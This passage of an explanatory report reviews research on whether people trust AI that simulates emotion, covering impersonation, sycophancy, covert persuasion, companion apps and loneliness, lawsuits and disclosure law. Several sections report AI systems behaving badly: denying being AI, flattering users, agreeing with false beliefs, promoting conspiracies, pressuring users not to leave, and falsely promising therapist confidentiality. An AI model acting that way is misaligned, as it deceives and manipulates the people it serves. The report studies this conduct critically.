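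Participants trusted the machine more than the person, based on the average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Forty-six percent installed the app the machine recommended, and 18% installed the one the person recommended.

The difference in compliance was reported as significant, but it amounts to about ten people against four. An exact test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. Also, the person recommended a puzzle app and the machine recommended a productivity app, which some participants may simply have found more useful.

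Participants thought both partners were human, so mistaken identity can't explain why the machine did better. Its manner is a more likely reason. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The human partners had little training and less at stake than real scammers, so they may have been easy to beat.

The study also can't show how much trust the false identity added, since no group knew that one partner was a machine. The best available clue is the closeness experiment by Kleinert et al., in which people felt slightly closer to a partner they believed was human.

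After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that you knew all along. Hindsight might make people overstate their earlier suspicions, but it wouldn't help them pick the right partner. The participants had evidently noticed differences, but most had not taken them as signs of a machine. This resembles the gap between warned and unwarned people in the avatar experiment described earlier.

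A few participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all decided that their partner was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the denial. Asking is a poor test, because a model can give a false answer. The researchers put direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" to models from three companies that had been instructed to pose as human, and the models never disclosed that they were AI.

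Installing a free app is much less risky than handing over savings, so the 46% doesn't predict how many people would lose money. The study still shows that an AI can keep up a human identity for a week with people who aren't looking for a machine, and win enough trust that some do what it asks.

### Warm models make more mistakes

People who know they are talking to a machine may still assume that a caring reply is also accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether that assumption is safe. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions.

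The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Test | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 percentage points |
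| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Across all the tests, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points, though the paper's abstract reports a larger rise of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a wrong belief and expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

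Training in general doesn't seem to cause the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the models made about as many errors as before, or fewer. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, though by less and not as consistently as training did.

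All five models date from 2024, and no one seems to have replicated the result with newer ones. Commercial developers may also use training methods that preserve accuracy better. The result shows that making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy, but not that it always does.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results don't show whether people believe a warm model's mistakes. A Russian news report, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 adults false health advice. A chatty, human-like style made people more confident that the advice was right. Checking the facts protected them, but only about half did so.

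In another experiment, participants read replies about personal conflicts that either took the user's side or criticised the user, in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style didn't affect whether participants thought the user was right. Tone may matter more when people have no opinion of their own, as with an unfamiliar health claim, than when they are judging a quarrel, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

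### Flattery raises trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the conflict experiment and two others on flattery, with 2,405 participants in total. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. The researchers first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of conflicts where people on Reddit had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

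In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

People who talked to the supportive model about their own conflict felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. Participants in those experiments also wrote to the other person, and half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

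The researchers measured trust in a system's competence, such as whether it is capable and dependable, and trust in its character, such as whether it is truthful and has goodwill. In the live conversations, flattery raised trust in the model's competence by about 8% and in its character by about 9%. People were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

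Most readers of the imagined conflicts had judged the user to be in the wrong, so people who trusted the supportive reply more were putting more trust in worse advice. The live conversations are harder to interpret. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report telling the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Each model's side was set before the user told the story, so neither model deserved much trust. Without a neutral model for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from unfair criticism.

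Questionnaires alone can't measure overtrust, because people can say they distrust a machine and still be swayed by it. In the second experiment with imagined conflicts, everyone read machine-written replies, but some participants believed the reply came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. On a scale from 0 to 7, those who believed it came from an AI rated its competence about 0.6 points lower and its character about 1.1 points lower than the others did, but the reply changed their views of the conflict just as much.

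People reward other misleading behaviour with trust, not just flattery. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people reported more trust in AI after talking to one that promoted the theory. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in these experiments, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. The other models were much less effective at promoting them when instructed to give only accurate information. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief.

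### Is hidden influence stronger?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether influence works best when people don't notice it. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

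Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large (0.36 versus 0.034).

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot could influence users only when they raised the subject, and people rarely ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that policy. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The result is therefore better evidence of how often covert influence gets a chance to work than of its effect when it does.

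Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of secrecy in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with the same GPT-5.6 chatbot, instructed to persuade them with facts and conceal that goal. The experiment varied only the information on the screen.

| What the screen disclosed | Shift towards the chatbot's view (100-point scale) |
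|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| That it was an AI, and its instructions to persuade | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose halved the effect, and made people argue back more and rate the chatbot as colder. They may have reacted partly to the chatbot's instructions to hide its goal, which the notice also quoted.

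The results of the two experiments are compatible. Concealing the purpose of a conversation about an issue can make it more persuasive, but someone who has to hide that purpose in everyday chats will rarely get to discuss the issue.

People can be easier to persuade when they know the persuader is a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a model argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the message came from an AI. But the effect doesn't always appear.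 Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages shifted opinions by almost ten points whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

### Emotional appeals are different

Hidden emotional influence could still be strong despite the small effect Velez and colleagues found, because their chatbot argued about a policy and they measured opinions. A scammer posing as a friend doesn't need a particular subject, since even messages about the weather or a bad day at work can build trust. The scammer eventually makes the request openly, as in the WhatsApp experiment, and hides only their identity and motive.

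Research on the strongest AI persuaders also has limited relevance to emotion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly by supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match a model restricted to human speed and message length. The models also raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers. Charity appeals often draw on sympathy as well as reason, but the study doesn't show how much the emotional content contributed.

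The speaker's identity may matter more for expressions of feeling than for arguments, because listeners can check an argument's facts whoever makes it, while an expression of concern is worth less if the speaker feels none. In the small Mandarin voice experiment, labeling the voice as human made listeners more willing to donate. However, nobody seems to have compared an argument with an emotional appeal under both labels in one study.

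*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false friend's affection is manipulation in this sense, even if everything the friend says about an app or investment is true.

There is little evidence from outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. Chatbots may have better opportunities to influence people through hidden advertising, because people often ask them what to buy. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants said undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's replies had affected their decisions. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, so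 this is weaker evidence than a measured change in what they bought.

### When people trust machines too little

People also place too little trust in some machines. An AI label made readers doubt even true headlines. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants put less trust in the model that argued against a conspiracy theory than in the one that promoted it.

Another sign of distrust is that people penalise political campaigns for using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an experiment with 1,800 people in the US and UK. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because someone can accept that an AI's message is accurate and still object to a campaign using AI to talk to voters.

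It is also unclear whether people are wrong to rate empathetic replies lower when the replies are labelled as AI. People who want someone to share their feelings may be right to value a machine's reply less. But if they also ignore its sound advice to see a doctor, they trust it too little. The same person might believe a warm model's wrong answer because it sounds kind and reject a blunt model's correct one, so a general warning to trust AI less would prevent some mistakes and cause others.

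## Does knowing it is a machine protect users of companion apps?

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine protects users against impersonation, but they can still become attached to it, depend on it or see less of their friends. Someone who downloads a companion app, a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional support over time, has chosen to talk to software. Failing to recognize a machine therefore can't explain most of the harms that users and their families report. In experiments, talking to a sympathetic chatbot does relieve loneliness for a while, but few of the longer trials found a lasting benefit, and the largest found harm.

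### Social reactions to an obvious machine

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's words into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy, though it had no information about what unhappiness is.

Weizenbaum later described how a secretary, who had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. People usually want privacy for a personal conversation, and knowing that ELIZA was a program evidently didn't remove that wish. The request doesn't necessarily show the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit simple programs with understanding, because the secretary may have wanted privacy without believing that ELIZA understood anything.

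In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University studied such habits in experiments known as "computers are social actors". In one, people used a computer tutor and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a colleague to their face. Yet participants denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass and colleagues concluded that people apply social rules automatically when a machine uses language and takes turns, without believing that it has feelings.

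The habit may fade as people get used to a technology. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment and found that people were no longer polite to a desktop computer. This is only mildly reassuring about companion apps, because a current chatbot can remember a user's bad week, ask about it and express affection, which gives people far more to respond to than a tutoring program did.

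### Do users think the chatbot feels anything?

A user can know that a chatbot is a machine and still think it has feelings. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds rated it above the lowest score, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher.

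An answer just above the minimum may only mean "I can't rule it out", so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious. The link with use could also run either way. Talking to a chatbot may make it seem more like a mind, or people who are open to the idea may enjoy talking to it more. Other evidence suggests most people are sceptical. Participants in Raveendhran and Foulk's workplace experiments rated AI's capacity for empathy far below that of humans. Neither sample consisted of companion users, who may well think differently.

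Scepticism doesn't prevent closeness either. Participants in the experiment by Kleinert et al. grew closer even to a partner they believed was an AI.

### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of a benefit. The researchers first studied reviews of companion apps, in which users credited the apps with making them less lonely. Reviews can't establish that, because people who gained nothing may have left without writing one, so the researchers then ran experiments.

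Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which people talked to one of several chatbots for 15 minutes. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly. A chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it the most, by about as much as talking to another person did. People who talked to such a chatbot for 15 minutes a day over a week also felt less lonely.

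A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that the companion helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an AI built for practical tasks, and attributes the relief to "feeling heard". In the earlier finding, AI-written replies to people's own troubles also made them feel more heard, but only until they learned the source. The companion's users evidently felt relief even though they knew it was a machine.

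The human in the comparison was a stranger, so the result doesn't mean that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The experiments also mainly measured how people felt soon after a chat. A daily conversation might relieve loneliness each time without making it any less frequent.

### What happens over several weeks

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested whether the benefit lasts. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

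The human partners had some advantages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could also become a real friend. These advantages make it unfair to use the comparison to judge who writes better messages, but not to judge what a lonely student should do.

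OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known of the longer trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

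The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some advantages for the voice versions, which faded with heavy use. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

That last finding, which attracted most of the attention, is a correlation even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

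Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used steering vectors to vary how relationship-seeking a model's behaviour was. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one kind of behaviour. In trials with 3,534 people, relationship-seeking models were appealing at first and became less so over four weeks, but signs of attachment grew, as did people's intention to seek AI companionship in future.

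Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which some theories also use to explain addiction. Models set to a moderate level were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so a company looking for loyal users wouldn't need an extreme design. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. The pattern is also relevant to the failed politeness experiment, because people got used to these chatbots in the sense that they enjoyed them less, but they also became more attached to them.

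In the largest trial, people asked to have daily personal conversations with an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). People in the AI group also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they had found the conversations pleasant.

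Random assignment makes it hard to explain this result by lonely people seeking out chatbots, but it doesn't show how large the harm was. If most participants finished, a sample this size could detect an average change of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is far too small for most people to notice in themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The control group had no daily task, and writing about personal matters every evening might make people brood even in a paper diary. The trial would have been more informative with a third group who wrote every evening without an AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. The participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to, whereas companion users have sought it out.

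Some results are more encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a six-week study of college students, in which those who used a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being at the end than those without the app. In a New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A decline without a comparison group is weak evidence, because people often join such programmes at a low point and would have improved anyway. Still, the benefits and harms could differ between groups, since a housebound 85-year-old may have few human conversations for a chatbot to displace.

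### Harm without any emotional conversation

A chatbot can affect people's social lives even if they never confide in it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked the main services. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

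Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If loneliness follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen person who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported, but their mood and general well-being didn't change. In a survey two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

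The control group had less reason to stay in the study, because its members could earn a bonus of $5.71 for giving up AI, while the others could earn $80. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If sociable people were more likely to leave the control group, those who remained would look lonelier for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers found similar effects when they adjusted for dropouts, but the adjustment can correct only for differences they had measured.

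When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42.3% reported little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Some asked family members for recipes. Someone who normally asks ChatGPT for recipes instead of a parent already knows it is a machine, so that knowledge can't prevent this kind of lost contact.

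| Trial | Participants and length | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | AI friend, texting a student, journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Types of ChatGPT voice and conversation | No significant differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 people, four weeks | How strongly the model sought a relationship | More attachment, no discernible benefit |
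| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Daily personal AI conversation or usual life | Lonelier and less satisfied with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less lonely after two weeks without AI |

The trials in the table leave out the people the public debate centres on, those who chose a companion, have talked to it for months and may love it. Researchers could ask them to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, but attached users might refuse or suffer from the separation.

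### Lonely people and heavy users

For long-term companion users, the evidence is mostly observational. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who used AI for emotional or relational purposes felt lonely always or often, compared with 18% of everyone else. It also found that 17% of people with four or five complaints from a list that included insomnia, nervousness and depression used AI this way, compared with 6% of people with none. We would expect these figures if unhappy people turn to chatbots for comfort, even if the chatbots did them no harm.

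Tracking the same people over time can show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the clearer result was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

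Both directions have some support, and the answer depends partly on what the researchers asked. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. The order of events makes this more convincing than a single survey, but a third cause, such as a worsening illness, could still keep someone at home, lower their well-being and leave them more time for the app.

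Many users are neither in distress nor on the apps all day. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?* describes a survey of 404 regular companion users. In the survey, 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness, and 14% used them to discuss personal issues and mental health. Only 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Averages across a group like this could hide serious dependence in a few people.

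### When users try to say goodbye

Companion apps also use displays of emotion to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play a human user in chats with six popular apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined the app's reply, collecting 200 replies from each app.

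About two in five of these 1,200 responses used at least one of six tactics. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or implied that the chatbot would be hurt. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

Examining the apps' responses shows only how common the tactics are, so the researchers also tested their effect on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. That ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who gets an ordinary farewell has little reason to write again. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some felt manipulated but still replied politely, which recalls the people who were kind to the computer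 tutor.

These tactics can work without the user holding a false belief about the chatbot. A user can be curious about what it was going to say, or annoyed enough to answer back, while being certain that it will not miss them. In the experiments, people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to abandon the app, but they had to recognise the purpose of the message, which is different from knowing that a machine produced it.

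The chats in these experiments were short, and participants had no history with the chatbot. How this affected the results is unclear. A new user can leave without regret, while someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might feel guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore the appeals to stay.

### Adolescents

The trials described above mainly studied adults, including university students, so they provide little evidence about younger teenagers. This gap is serious because many American teenagers regularly use AI as a conversation partner. Teenagers have less experience of friendship and romance to compare with an AI companion, which is a reason for concern but not evidence of harm.

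The best-known case shows that knowing a chatbot is a machine may make little difference. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her complaint alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to pass themselves off as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. *The New York Times* reported that month that the boy had known the character he talked to wasn't a real person, and that a notice above the chats told users that the character's words were made up. If that account is right, he was deeply attached to the character even though he knew it wasn't real. The account doesn't establish what caused his death.

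Regulators have also focused on young users. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC did not accuse the companies of breaking the law in this order. Two months later, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

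### People in crisis

People who are suicidal or losing touch with reality should also be studied separately, because an average over thousands of healthy volunteers can hide effects on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is over a million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure whether talking to ChatGPT makes them safer or puts them in more danger.

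Some users believe that a companion saved them. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, about 30 people, said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. It would be wrong to dismiss their accounts, but they don't prove that companions prevent suicide. The study had no comparison group to indicate what would have happened without Replika, and it could not survey users who had died.

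Knowing that the listener is a machine may even encourage people to confide in it, since they worry less about being judged. That could help someone who would otherwise tell nobody. But this knowledge doesn't change how the chatbot replies, and models trained to be warmer made more mistakes when users mentioned feeling sad. A chatbot may be a useful first contact if it recognises an emergency and points to human help, but it could make things worse if it agrees with someone who feels hopeless.

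### What the courts have established

As of late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published on an app maker's website.

The main ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed without deciding whether they were true. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims, but Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

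Garcia and the companies settled before trial, and in October 2026 she permanently withdrew the suit. Moen reports that three other families' suits against the same company ended the same way that month. The court record doesn't give the terms of Garcia's settlement, and a settlement is not a finding that either side was right.

Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions revenue problems as well as lawsuits, so the bankruptcy doesn't show whether the claims in those lawsuits are true.

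State governments have brought the newer cases. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, including children, to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour and notes, in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, that the company has since added safety measures. Oberoi made only a few attempts, on the current version, so they can't show what an earlier version wrote to other users.

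Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list eight more states that announced suits against the company on 14 October. These eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't represent eight independent investigations. Moen describes the state cases as consumer-protection suits and found no rulings in them by 25 October.

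Another dispute concerns users' private conversations with their companions, which are among Character.AI's assets for sale or licence. The auction was due on 1 December 2026. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), Jones describes a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. The filing cites a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones argues that the court should delay the sale until it knows whether the company had the right to collect the data.

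### Which harms would certainty prevent?

If every user always knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, automated romance scams would be much harder, because the victim has to believe the admirer is human. It would also be much harder to pass off a chatbot's messages as one's own on a dating app. Users of companion apps would gain some protection too, because no character could convince them that a real person had taken over the conversation.

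Being certain that it was a machine would only partly protect someone talking to the chatbot posing as a therapist. They would know it had no professional licence, because software can't hold one. But they might still believe the promise of privacy, since a company could in principle keep its users' conversations secret. To judge that promise, they would need to know who stores the conversations and what happens to those records if the company fails.

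Being certain that a companion is a machine might weaken users' attachment without removing it. The best clue is again the experiment by Kleinert et al., in which the AI label made people feel only slightly less close. But that was one short conversation with a stranger, and it is unknown whether the difference would shrink or grow over a year. Certainty might not weaken the chatbot's influence at all, since people in the flattery experiments were swayed as much by a supposed AI as by a supposed person.

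Knowing for certain that a companion is a machine would not reduce the time users spend with it instead of other people, and would do little to protect them from appeals to their curiosity. It also would not stop people grieving when a company alters or withdraws their companion. In February 2023 Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app, and some users described the change as a bereavement, though they had always known their companions were software. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of such disruptions probably depend on the type of change and how the company handles it. The company controls both, and it also decides whether its chatbot tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

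## What should be disclosed, and when?

A chatbot should tell people that it is a machine at the start of a conversation and whenever they ask. This takes almost no effort and removes the false belief that impersonation depends on. The case for repeating the notice every few hours is weaker, because most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a machine. Rules on how a chatbot behaves, such as whether it may try to keep users from leaving, address the harms of those apps more directly.

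### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose a companion app offers a character called Mia. The app could state above the chat that Mia is a machine, and remind the user every three hours that she isn't human. If the user posts a picture that the app made, the picture could be labeled so that other people know it is machine-made. The app could also state that Mia has no feelings.

The line above the chat and the label on the picture give people information they may not have. For most users, a reminder can work only by drawing their attention to something they already know. The company can't check whether the statement about feelings is true.

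The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a bill from March of that year, would have required apps to tell users that the companion is a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The notice would have had to be spoken or in bold capitals of at least 16 points. The law New York passed requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

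The shorter wording is easier to defend. A company knows that a program writes the messages, but no accepted test can show that the program feels nothing. The longer wording would probably also reduce users' comfort more, since doubts about shared feeling seem to account for much of the label effect. A company could instead disclose facts it knows. For example, if the program does nothing between conversations, telling users this would help them judge Mia's claim to have been thinking about them all day.

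### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets the EU's disclosure rules. A July amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment left Article 50 in place with one narrow exception. The deadline for companies with generative systems already on the market to start marking their output passed on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

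Three of the duties in Article 50 matter most for simulated emotion:

- Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI.
- Companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must put marks in the output that software can read, and make a way of detecting them available.
- Businesses and other professional users must label deep fakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. They must also label some text on matters of public interest.

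Under the guidelines on these duties that the European Commission (2026) published in July, one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but companion apps will probably need periodic reminders because users may become attached or dependent. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The models that Gressel and colleagues instructed to pose as human would have failed this requirement.

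Much of the emotional writing that researchers have tested needs no visible label under these rules. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and the duty to identify a chatbot applies only when the recipient interacts with it directly. Someone who pastes a model's condolences into a text message, or uses a model to flirt on a dating app, therefore has no duty under Article 50 to disclose this. A customer-service worker who properly reviews an AI's reply can also send it without a notice. Written jokes and sympathy can't be deep fakes, because the term covers only images, audio and video. Satirical deep fakes do need a label, but it must not interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

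California, New York and China have laws specifically on chatbots that offer companionship. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's law has applied since November 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) contains the law's rule on notices. China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026.

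| Rule | When people must get the notice | Does the duty depend on whether they could tell? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, chatbots | By the first interaction | Yes, it lapses if the machine is obvious |
| EU, marks for software | When they check the content | No |
| EU, deep fakes | At first exposure | Yes, the content must be able to pass as authentic |
| California, all users | No set time | Yes, a reasonable person would have to be misled |
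| California, users known to be minors | No set time for the first notice, then at least every three hours | No |
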